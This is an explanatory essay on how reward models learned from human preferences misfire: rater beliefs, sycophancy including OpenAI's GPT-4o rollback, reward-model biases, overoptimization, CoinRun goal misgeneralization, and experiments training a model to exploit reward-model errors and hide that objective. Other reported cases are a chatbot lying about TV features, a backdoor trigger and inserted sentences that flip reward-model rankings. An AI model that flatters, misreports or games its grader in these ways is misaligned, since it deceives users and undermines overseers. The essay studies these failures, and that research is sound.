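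Having people compare D with E would solve this if the developers think of such messages and the raters choose as patients would. But a rater who isn't facing surgery may find E kinder and choose it. That comparison then counts as evidence for the phrase-counting function and against the comfort function the developers wanted.

### Ends and means

A patient wants to be less afraid for its own sake, but a rater who picks a message containing an apology probably values the apology only as a way to make patients less afraid. Her choice reflects both her wish to reduce patients' fear and her belief that an apology will help.

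*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates the problem with an example in which Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. She would make the same choice whether she enjoys vegetables or dislikes them but wants to be healthy. If she enjoys them, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream.

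The main example is an environment with three states. The agent starts in a common state worth 0, passes through an intermediate state worth −1, and reaches a goal worth a large amount. It then returns to the common state, where it has to spend a long time before it can try again. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and each round takes about 100 steps, so repeating the rounds earns about 1 per step. Now suppose the learned reward function gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, because people value it as a step towards the goal. The agent then stays in the intermediate state, since 5 per step is more than it would earn by repeating the rounds. By the people's own standard, it loses 1 per step, which is the worst any policy could do.

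Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach again. They also prove that a common method of reward learning produces the mixture. The method assumes that people judge a stretch of behaviour only by the rewards within it, but people also think about where it leads. If they do, and the comparisons are between single steps, the learned function ranks states by everything people expect to follow from them. The theorem assumes that these expectations are correct, so training can go wrong even when the raters are not mistaken.

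Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and others, in which an agent learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a learned reward function. The player has to cross a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues say their exact definition of mixing is probably too strict for real environments. A single message before surgery also has no intermediate state to stay in. The danger is greater for a system that deals with the same patient repeatedly. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward whenever a patient resists washing their hands for a minute. It might keep asking for one minute without building up to a cure, because a cured patient would stop coming.

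A rater's beliefs about how to reach a goal can also change, and then part of the rating is out of date. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on a grid. She prefers the path that goes left because she believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. If she finds out that the left edge is a dead end, she will prefer the other path, though she still wants the treasure. But a reward function that has learned to value the left edge doesn't record the belief behind her choice, so it keeps rewarding the robot for going there.

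Suppose the hospital discovers that an apology makes patients suspect something has gone wrong. The raters could change their choices that afternoon, but the reward model would keep adding points for apologies until someone retrained it. A rater's opinion of an apology depends on what she believes about patients, so the reward reflects her beliefs at the time of rating. A system that later acquires a better world model is still trained on a reward based on those old beliefs.

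Marklund and Van Roy propose fitting two functions to the choices, one for what the person wants and one for what she expects to follow from each state. In their simulations, this recovers the goal even when the choices rest on false beliefs. Their proof covers environments with a finite list of states, which nobody has for a frightened patient.

### The conditions clause in practice

Paid raters work in conditions that differ from those a philosopher might call suitable, such as full attention and no mistakes of fact. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgments made under instructions and time pressure, and warns that a rater may reward an answer for sounding confident when it is wrong. Lambert mentions influences that are easy to overlook when specifying suitable conditions: the opening of an answer can affect the choice too much, and people may find a model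 less intelligent if it replies too fast. He also leaves open whether professional raters follow the preferences in their instructions or their own values.

The system under training can make the conditions worse. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a chatbot that advises shoppers. The shopper can't see the products' features and has to rely on the chatbot when deciding whether to buy. Buying a product with the required feature was worth up to 1, buying one without it was worth −1, and buying nothing was worth 0. When the feedback came straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the actual benefit fell below zero, so shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot claimed that two of the three on offer had it when none did.

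The researchers then simulated what happened after the purchase and collected the feedback once the outcome was known. Satisfaction and benefit now rose together. The shoppers and raters in the training runs were language models, but in a separate online study with people, the chatbot trained on later feedback also gave better results and left users more satisfied. The feedback still measured satisfaction, but asking for it after shoppers knew what they had bought was enough to make it better reflect what they wanted.

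A related problem is *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that reward models sometimes score sycophantic answers above truthful ones. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this can start with the raters. If raters tend to favour answers that go along with a user's false belief, those answers can get higher average scores than answers that correct it. Even light training against such scores then strengthens the bias already in the reward, and the policy agrees more often. Scores that favoured agreement were common in the paper's experiments.

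In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons users can press after a reply. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

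OpenAI's checks before release had much the same weakness as the training. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI released it because of the good results with users. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later. OpenAI said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

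These ratings came from the people the model was supposed to help. They were the right people to ask, but they were judging advice they hadn't yet acted on. OpenAI doesn't give separate figures for the thumbs-up signal, so we can't tell from its account how much of the damage that signal did.

### When the rater is an AI system

Developers increasingly use a language model to make the comparisons. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and describes a turn towards "alignment without humans". Some of the papers justify this turn by saying that human raters are expensive, slow or unreliable about their own preferences. Others use simulated people, as Liang and colleagues did.

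The review also found that researchers seldom say what the ratings are supposed to measure. Of the 94 papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences in their place, and 91% didn't specify whose values they meant. The review classed 53% as treating values as unchanging, but this figure is unreliable because pairs of reviewers agreed on that question only about half the time. The papers date from 2016 to 2024 and came from a search that favoured highly cited work, so they are better evidence about published research than about what companies do now. Lambert reports that academic studies find AI preference data roughly as good as human data, while leading companies still regard their human data as a competitive advantage. The mix of human and AI preference data used to train the latest models isn't public.

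An AI judge can solve some of the problems with rating conditions. It doesn't get tired at the end of a shift, and developers can give it the rater's identity, the hospital's findings about apologies, or a description of what happened to the patient afterwards. But it judges by predicting how people would respond or by applying written principles. Like the colour-blind decorator's choices, its verdicts are as good as its beliefs about other people. If it has learned that warm wording comforts patients, it will prefer message E to message D, and it has no fear of surgery that could make "whatever happens" sound wrong. A reward model trained on these verdicts then predicts the judge's predictions of how people would respond.

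### Whether a frozen reward model is a rigidified response

Someone who hopes that training ties a system's goal to human responses could argue that the missing inputs are an advantage, because they make the reward model resemble a rigidified concept in two ways. First, once developers stop training the reward model, its scores no longer depend on how people change. If everyone became callous, it would still score cruelty as people do today. Second, a system couldn't raise its score by changing what people approve of.

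Freezing a reward model does make it stable, but it fixes something different from what a rigidified equation fixes. A rigidified equation refers to how present people *would* respond to anything, including things nobody has thought of yet. A frozen reward model contains a prediction of their responses, fitted to a limited range of inputs. In the hospital example, both functions fit the ratings of A, B and C, and developers could freeze either one. If they froze the phrase-counting function, they would preserve a count of warm phrases but not the patients' actual dispositions, which favour D over E.

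Freezing also preserves the conditions under which people gave their ratings and what they believed at the time. A rater who prefers apologies today would choose differently if someone told her that apologies alarm patients. She already has this disposition, so a rigidified equation with a sensible conditions clause would include it, but the frozen model includes only the choices she made before anyone told her.

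Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that any fixed encoding of values will stop fitting as AI systems change the world it applies to. His example is a system trained to be "transparent" when this meant giving clear explanations. The system later becomes able to write clear explanations that don't match how it reached its answers. "Transparent" could now mean either clear or faithful, and the old ratings don't distinguish the two because the raters never had to. Spizzirri thinks new ratings wouldn't help, since raters can't reliably tell a faithful explanation from a merely convincing one. This assumes that raters see only the explanation. If researchers could check explanations against what happens inside the model, they could tell the raters which ones were unfaithful.

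Developers often don't leave a reward model frozen for long. Lambert explains that models differ in how they write, so comparisons work best on outputs from the model in training or a close relative. Meta collected the preference data for its Llama 2 models in 14 stages. Each new stage covers more of the current system's outputs, and it also lets the scores follow any change in the raters since the last stage. A developer who wanted to keep "cruel" fixed to today's human responses would therefore have to give up some of that coverage.

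## Which features reward models rely on

The hospital's ratings fit both the comfort function and the phrase-counting function. To find out what a real reward model has learned, researchers have it score answers to which such functions would give different scores, or change one property of an answer and see whether the score changes. If preference training selects a concept of quality that the base model already had, the better answer should still score higher when only the wording, length or language changes. If training instead attaches the score to features that accompanied good ratings, such changes should often make the worse answer score higher.

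### What the base model contributes

A reward model begins with the representations of its base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of these representations survives training on human preferences. They studied ten leading open-weight reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and the others on Google's Gemma.

The researchers gave a reward model a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", scored every token in the model's fixed vocabulary as an answer, and ranked the results. A token is a word or a piece of a word. In an earlier study with this method, a Gemma-based reward model scored variations of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored variations of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

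To measure the difference, Christian and colleagues used 54 prompts, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst. They compared how the models ranked words that experts had already sorted into "agency" words, about individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and "communion" words, about relationships ("love", "friends"). For the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, so the models weren't just giving high scores to familiar words. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the Gemma-based models' top ten tokens included five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models' top ten also included more communion words than agency words, but by a smaller margin (3.67 to 2.33).

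The results were less clear for a second word list, which covers five moral themes. Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher as answers for the greatest thing and lower as answers for the worst, as one would expect if they valued care more. But they ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher for both, which looks less like a difference in values.

The same split between agency and communion appeared in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma themselves assign to words, even before any training to follow instructions. Christian and colleagues also asked what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. Training on a reward makes high-scoring answers more probable, so they could work backwards from the change in probability. If Gemma gives a word probability *p* and Llama gives it *q*, the implied reward grows with log(*q*/*p*). This ratio can be enormous for junk tokens that neither model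 would ever produce, so they weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

*score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)*

A word with probabilities *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.4 has a weighted score of about 0.35. A junk token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in ten million has a far larger ratio of *q* to *p*, but its weighted score is less than a millionth. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama with a Gemma model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

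To test whether more preference data would remove this influence, the researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the models narrowed early on, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice", and the Llama-based one for words like "families", so each moved towards the other. Further runs used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. The choice of dataset made little difference, but the amount of data mattered, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate the gap.

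Two other results suggest that 100,000 comparisons is not a general threshold. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family of base models, still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma after 100,000 comparisons. A pair of reward models from another research group still differed widely from each other after more than 630,000 comparisons. That group's method preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and may also preserve its leanings.

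The ratings were identical within each matched pair, so they can't explain why the scores differed. This partly supports the view that base models supply human concepts, because people value both love and freedom. But if the score for "greatest" were tied to those raters' responses, it shouldn't depend on which company's model the developers started from. One-word answers to grand questions are probably rare in preference data, and a base model's biases should matter most where there is little data. The earlier study found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, but these are still much shorter than the answers people usually rate.

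### Length, formatting and refusals

Other features have less to do with what people value. Long answers are more common among the winners than the losers in preference datasets, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists other biases found in current reward models, including sycophancy, overconfidence, and a preference for redundant whitespace and invented supporting details. Some of these features are simple enough to measure with a few lines of code. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length by counting characters and a preference for multiple paragraphs by counting line breaks.

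Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, searched for such cues automatically. A language model proposes surface patterns and writes each one as a small test that a computer can run, such as whether an answer has more than a certain number of list items. The program then keeps the patterns that predict the label both in one part of the data and in a held-out part. They applied this method to RewardBench 2, a widely used test of reward models with six subsets.

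In the safety subset, the strongest cue was an apologetic refusal, with an odds ratio of 161, where 1 would mean the cue carries no information. Length still had an odds ratio of 2.0 in the ties subset, which its makers designed to be neutral. Length and formatting were also the main cues in the Focus subset, but there they predicted rejection. Markdown headers predicted the label for factual questions, and a teacher-like opening line predicted it for mathematics. For precise instruction-following, none of the 95 candidate patterns qualified as a cue.

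These are patterns in the test data, and Ravuru and Srivastava didn't check whether any reward model uses them. That check matters because a model may not use every pattern in a dataset. In their work on another task, logical inference, one language model relied on nine of ten cues they had validated in the dataset, and another relied on six. Preferring an apologetic refusal may also be legitimate, since refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request.

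RM-Bench, another test of reward models, sets style against correctness more directly by pairing right and wrong answers written in different styles. In its easy comparisons the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in its hard ones the wrong answer does. In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small reward model in the standard way on 10,000 pairs that GPT-4o had labelled. It chose the right answer in 91.9% of the easy comparisons. In the hard ones it usually chose the elaborate wrong answer and was right only 13.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

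GPT-4o scored 48.2% on the hard comparisons, so the small model had a much stronger bias than its teacher. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network on the existing answers and labels in a public preference dataset, it scored 43.2%. The strength of the bias therefore depends heavily on the training pairs. If a strong model writes one answer in a pair and a weak model writes the other, the answers tend to differ in length and polish as well as correctness, and a network can learn to tell them apart by polish alone.

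The problem extends beyond small models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found biases in state-of-the-art reward models, including sycophancy and overconfidence, and could correct only some of them. It also warns that a reward model may favour the writing style of its own base model. A policy built on the same base would then earn extra reward for writing in that style.

### When rewording reverses the result

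A reward model that scored only the meaning of answers would keep the same ranking of two answers after they were carefully paraphrased. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested this on four reward models, starting with pairs that each model had ranked correctly.

For the paraphrases, the researchers calculated which words in each answer most influenced its score. They had GPT-4o reword the answers at those points without changing the meaning, and repeated this up to 15 times or until the ranking reversed. In a second test, they kept the original wording and added a sentence to each answer, warning that the better one might be harmful or misleading and saying that the worse one was helpful and safe. In the paper's example, these additions made a reward model prefer the wrong date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence.

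One of the four was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading reward model. It ranked only 61.9% of the pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data correctly. Paraphrasing reversed 41% of those correct rankings, and the added sentences reversed 36%. Another of the models had been trained on deliberately corrupted data, and adding a meaningless trigger word to the prompt reversed 92.5% of its correct rankings.

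These rates come from a search that stopped once it found a reversal, so they show that reversals exist but not how often ordinary rewording causes them. Some of the changes might also have swayed human raters. In one pair about drinking, the better answer originally suggested that the user turns to alcohol when stressed. The paraphrase began with "Wow" and called alcohol the user's "go-to", which a rater could reasonably like less. A rater could also reasonably mark down an answer with a warning label, because the label gives a reader who can't check the answer a reason to distrust it.

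To see what had changed inside the networks, the researchers used *sparse autoencoders*. A network's internal state at a given layer is a list of numbers, each of which usually helps represent many things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to convert this list into a much longer one, here with 16,384 entries, and to rebuild the original from it. Only a few of the entries are active at a time. They often correspond to single recognisable patterns, so they are a better guide to a model's learned features than the original numbers.

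The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary pairs from those in which rewording had reversed the ranking. For paraphrases, it was right 94.6% of the time when given the Skywork model's sparse features, but only 50.9% of the time, about chance, when given the raw internal state. Some of the accuracy with sparse features came from recognising GPT-4o's style, since it fell to 72.5% when Claude wrote the paraphrases.

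Repairing the scores was harder. A learned correction based on the sparse features restored the right ranking in 81.3% of the pairs with added sentences, but only 20.5% of the paraphrased pairs. In the model with the corrupted training data, switching off the 200 features whose activation rose most under paraphrasing worked about as well as switching off 200 random ones. The paper suggests that paraphrasing shifts features that also carry legitimate content. If so, some of the features that respond to wording in this reward model also respond to substance, so its representation of quality isn't cleanly separate from the bad cues.

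### Transfer to new tasks and languages

Reward models also transfer surprisingly well to material that is very different from their training data. This transfer is the best evidence for the view that they learn a general concept of quality.

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) ran an early and unusually broad test, training reward models on one kind of instruction and testing them on another across 69 distribution shifts. Their largest model, LLaMA-30B, reached 84% accuracy on questions about US history after training only on Python programming. After training on easy visual puzzles, it got 75% of much harder ones right.

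But Clymer and colleagues had also written test cases to find out what had transferred. In one, the instruction was to name an animal that barks without answering in capitals, with a note that anyone who did use capitals would receive $100. The models often preferred the answer in capitals. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction was to give inaccurate ones, and answers that reflected common human misconceptions. The researchers concluded that the models were favouring answers that sounded like a certain kind of person in internet text, rather than evaluating whether an answer followed the instruction. This person is usually helpful and well informed but would break an instruction for money.

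Comparing the reward model with a much simpler rule supports this. The rule uses no preference training and always picks the answer whose text the base model predicts better. The trained LLaMA-30B agreed with this rule on 70% of the test examples and with the correct answer on 66%. But predictability itself may not have been the cue, because the rule's accuracy on the training data only weakly predicted how far the reward model would later repeat the rule's mistakes. Clymer and colleagues thought it more likely that preference training more easily picks up features that are common in the base model's training text, though they called their evidence for this weak. The later results on "Love" and "Freedom" fit that explanation.

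Larger models did better on the ordinary shifts but not, on average, on those designed to expose a wrong concept. The researchers made a benchmark from 15 of the hardest shifts and tried seven tuning methods on it. Even the best method scored near or below chance on six of the shifts. LLaMA-30B is now an old model, so these figures are a poor guide to the accuracy of current reward models. The test design is still relevant, because the hard comparisons in RM-Bench also set an attractive cue against the right answer, and the standard method still failed them in 2026.

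Later work confirms that reward models transfer between languages, within limits. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) cites two 2024 studies in which reward models trained only on English also worked in other languages. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), English-trained reward models picked the preferred answer in 57% to 68% of pairs in Korean, Thai and Chinese, while the base model without preference training did so in 51% to 60%. The gain reached 17 points for simple explanations in Chinese, but there was none for science questions in Korean. *Relic* (2025) found that reward models trained on widely used languages were often unreliable for Indian languages with little training text. Newer reward models seem to do better, as *CroCo* (2026) reports that a recent Skywork model beat earlier baselines on a test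 in 23 non-English languages.

The Korean, Thai and Chinese pairs were machine translations of English ones, and the 23-language test also uses translations. Translation keeps an answer's meaning, but also its relative length, list items, confident tone and apologies. A reward model that counted list items would therefore also transfer between languages. A better test would use pairs in the new language where the worse answer is longer and more polished.

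Evidence on generalisation to harder tasks and new subjects is mixed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes conflicting findings about language models in general. Some researchers found that training on easy examples prepares a model for hard ones almost as well as training on hard examples does, while others found that hard examples work better. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that existing reward models generalise poorly. It cites an experiment in which accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.69% when researchers replaced some words in the answers with random ones. This drop may overstate the problem, since random words also make the answers worse.

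*OpenReward* (2025) provides the most promising counterexample. Its reward model can look up outside evidence before it judges a long answer, so it doesn't have to rely on the answer's wording alone. After training on only 27,000 examples, it clearly beat strong competitors on tests from outside its training domain. Looking up documents helps the model check facts, but it can't look up whether a message will calm a particular patient.

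The GENIES results suggest that a reward model might transfer well because it has learned an abstract concept other than quality. Transfer results are often framed as a choice between an abstract concept of quality and a superficial cue that happens to transfer. "What a helpful, well-informed person would write" is an abstract concept that applies to history as well as Python, and in any language. It is different from "what follows the instruction", but the two favour different responses only in unusual cases. In the hospital, a reward model might learn to recognise what a kind person would write to a patient. This concept would transfer to Spanish and to the children's ward, but the model would still score a kind message that frightens patients above a dry one that calms them.

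### Rising scores and falling quality

Tests like these measure how often the reward model is right on a fixed set of answers. Training a policy demands more of the reward model, because the policy changes to produce whatever scores highest, including answers that the reward model overrates. This can lead to *overoptimization*, where the score keeps rising while the true quality falls.

The five hospital messages illustrate this. If the system can write only A, B and C, the message with the most warm phrases is C, which is also the most comforting. Suppose the system then learns to write E, while the phrase-counting function stays the same. Its score rises, but the comfort drops from 2 to −1.

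*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the best-known measurement, by Gao and others in 2023. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters to define the true quality of each answer. They then trained policies on imitations of the gold model and tracked how far each policy moved from its starting point. They measured this distance by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. The gold score at first rose with the square root of the distance, so moving four times as far roughly doubled the gain, but then it declined. Other researchers later found the same rise and fall in methods that don't use a reward model. Because Gao's gold standard was itself a model, the experiment couldn't detect errors that the gold model shared with its imitations.

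For Llama 2, Meta collected new ratings as the policy changed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the last. It also reports that too much training against any flawed scoring system eventually lowers output quality.

Errors in a reward model do not always make optimization harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model which added the same constant to every answer's true score would get every score wrong but still rank the answers correctly. The paper cites an analysis by Khalaf and others (2025) in which optimizing an imperfect score could lead to steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, or decline followed by recovery. The result depends on whether the errors favour the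 kinds of answers that optimization selects. A reward model that misjudged answers at random would do less harm than one that consistently overrated warm ones.

Researchers can measure this more cleanly in mathematics, because they can check a policy's answers directly. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained policies with four kinds of reward model. Besides the standard kind, they used GoalRM, which learns representations related to goals, InfoRM, which tries to filter out information irrelevant to the preference, and their own CausalRM. Before this training, the policy solved 66.9% of the test problems.

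| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Problems the policy solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM was less than two points worse than the standard reward model at ranking pairs, but the policy trained on it had a solve rate almost 20 points lower. During training, its predicted reward diverged sharply from the true accuracy. So accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, the usual way to compare reward models, can hide the errors that matter most in training. InfoRM was designed to prevent a policy from exploiting irrelevant features, so its result suggests that remedies for this problem may not work reliably.

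### Removing unwanted features

Yang and colleagues' CausalRM splits the network's internal representation of an answer into two parts and computes the score from only the first. A second predictor learns to predict the raters' choice from the other part, while training adjusts the representation to make those predictions fail. This is meant to put everything relevant to the preference in the first part and leave length, style and flattery in the second.

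To test CausalRM, researchers added a meaningless phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", to 80% of the winning answers in the training data and 20% of the losing ones. At test time the phrase appeared equally often in both. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the standard reward model and 1.7 points for CausalRM. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) ran a similar test with a planted sycophantic phrase, and its method also held up better than the alternatives.

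CausalRM's gains were smaller without a planted cue. On unfamiliar dialogue data, it ranked 62.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 59.7% for the standard model. On unfamiliar mathematics, the figures were 85.6% and 83.0%. On one of the dialogue datasets, CausalRM was no better than the standard model, and neither was far above chance.

Calling the first part of the representation "causal" also overstates what the method can guarantee. The method's training data contain only answers and choices, and it keeps whatever predicts the choices efficiently. The ratings of messages A, B and C, for example, don't mark warm phrases as the part to discard. If the raters choose warm messages because of the phrases, the phrases do cause their choices, though not the patients' comfort.

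Other remedies start from a list of known biases. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for the scores that one reward model gave to 50 pairs of answers. It identified six likely biases, including preferences for redundant elaboration, prestigious language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Retraining on examples that target these biases improved three reward models' scores on tests of bias and mostly preserved their general accuracy.

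Correcting one bias can make others worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when a reward model relies on several correlated features, penalising one pushes the policy towards the others. If developers penalise length, the most likely substitutes are sycophancy and a confident tone. The paper also cites work in which answers grew longer when a written checklist was used instead of a reward model, because about 90% of the checklist's weight was on things an answer should include.

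Zhou and colleagues changed the training pairs instead. They had GPT-4o correct bad answers with as few edits as possible. For example, a bad answer says that `L[0]` gives the last element of a Python list, and the corrected one says `L[-1]` in an otherwise identical sentence. A network can't learn to separate such a pair by length or polish. With these pairs and two other training changes, accuracy on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench rose from 13.6% to 32.2%, which is still worse than guessing. On the public dataset with its existing labels, the full method scored 42.0% on the hard comparisons, compared with 43.2% for standard training.

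More data of the same kind won't necessarily help either. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, build on a theoretical result about policies trained directly on comparisons. In their simplified model, the difference between two answers' scores has two parts:

*score difference = w₁ × (difference in quality) + w₂ × (difference in irrelevant features)*

Training sets the weights *w₁* and *w₂*. If winning answers have more warm phrases on average, or if warm phrases tend to accompany real quality, training makes *w₂* nonzero. Both patterns are properties of the population the examples come from, so *w₂* stays nonzero even with unlimited examples. This is compatible with Christian and colleagues' finding that more data reduced the influence of the base model. Extra comparisons can replace the base model's tendencies with the patterns in the data, but they can't correct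 those patterns.

The proposed solution is to add *ties*, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in irrelevant features. Each answer in a tie wins half the time, so the irrelevant features don't predict the winner, and *w₂* shrinks. Moya and colleagues showed that carefully chosen ties reduce the reliance on irrelevant features about as much as a larger number of random ones, including in language models. This method requires knowing that the two answers are equally good. The hospital's developers could make a pair by adding or removing an apology, but they would have to ask patients whether both versions were equally comforting.

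## What the trained system takes from the reward

Even a perfect reward model wouldn't guarantee that the trained system has the goal its developers want. Suppose the hospital's reward model scored every message exactly as waiting patients would. Training would strengthen whatever processing in the network led to high-scoring messages, usually without giving the policy the score as an input. That processing could be an estimate of the patient's fear, a habit of writing reassuring phrases, or a guess about what the reward model rewards. As long as these lead to the same messages, the scores can't determine which one training strengthens.

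*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training leaves a model's motivations more underspecified than its actions. Training scores the actions directly, but a motivation affects the score only through the actions it produces.

The best-known example comes from experiments with the video game CoinRun that Langosco and others published in 2022. As *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes them, the agent earned its reward by collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. It learned to run right, not to seek the coin. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles skilfully.

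In CoinRun, the agent earned the reward only for collecting the coin, which is what the researchers wanted. The reward was accurate, unlike in the case of the claw that seemed to grasp the ball, where the evaluators rewarded the wrong thing. Even an accurate reward can produce a goal attached to a learned feature if that feature and the intended target always occur together in training.

Unlike the CoinRun agent, a language model has read a great deal about rewards and the people who set them, so it could also learn to aim for its grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues call this *reward-seeking*. A reward-seeking model represents its grader, and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The grader can be a reward model in training, an automatic test or a monitor that checks the system after release. A model that reliably earns high reward without representing the grader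 is not reward-seeking.

Suppose the hospital system learned that its reward model had begun to penalise apologies. A reward-seeking system would stop apologising. A system with a habit of warm wording would keep apologising. So would a system that aimed to comfort patients, unless it took the penalty as a sign that apologies upset them.

### A model taught to exploit its reward model

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a model to aim at the grader's verdict. They started with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, and made up 52 errors for reward models to have, rather than using the biases towards length and formatting that researchers have measured. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate didn't belong, and lower scores to answers that advised seeing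 a doctor.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about these errors, including company memos, paper abstracts and a food blog. The model learned about the errors but exploited them about as rarely as before. The researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of them, first by having it imitate example answers that did so, and then through reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that actually had those 47 errors.

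They held back the other five errors, so this second stage never rewarded the model for exploiting them. One was a supposed preference for poems that end with a stanza about the poem itself. After training, the model exploited these five errors much more often too.

A further test used errors that the model had not read about before. The researchers gave it several news articles and asked about one of them, such as a report on a new solar panel. Another article described a newly discovered bias of reward models toward blocks of computer code. The model sometimes added a pointless code block to its answer about the solar panel. To check that it wasn't just copying any preference it read about, the researchers also used articles about the biases of other groups, such as mathematicians and academic reviewers. The trained model followed the reward models' supposed biases more often than the other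 groups', while the original model showed almost no difference.

Learning only 47 separate habits would not have led the model to write a stanza about the poem or add the code block. Marks and colleagues also repeated the training without the documents about reward models, and the resulting models exploited the held-out errors much less. So the wider behaviour depended on those documents as well as on the rewards.

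Marks and colleagues describe the model as having what philosophers call a *de dicto* desire, a desire for whatever fits a description. Suppose one woman wants to marry the richest man in town, whoever he is, and her friend wants to marry Tom, who happens to be the richest. If Tom loses his money, only the first woman changes her plans. Like hers, the model's goal is tied to a description: it is to do what reward models rate highly, whatever that is.

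The result also holds for a different model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents, then used direct preference optimisation on pairs of answers in which one exploited more of the errors than the other. This made the model exploit the held-out errors more often, while training it only to imitate high-scoring answers did not produce the same generalisation. A possible reason is that a pair also shows the model what made one answer score higher than another, while imitation shows it only what to write.

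Sheshadri and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to look inside the network, and found a feature that was active when the model recommended films, added needless decimal points or quoted a country's population for no reason. The same feature was active on the documents about reward-model errors. This suggests that the model had connected these different behaviours. But the feature was already active on chemistry and other technical subjects in the original Llama, and the researchers didn't switch it off to see whether the behaviours stopped.

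These experiments show that a language model can acquire a general goal of satisfying its grader, but not how often ordinary training produces one, because the researchers created most of the conditions that made it likely. They stated the grader's errors as explicit facts, made the rewards match those facts, and had one explanation cover all 47 trained behaviours. They also trained the models to hide the goal. A commercial model may get only scattered hints about its grader's errors, and many of its rewards will be unrelated to them.

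### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues looked for the same goal in models that nobody had trained to have it. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), studies checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. These are copies saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that targeted the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

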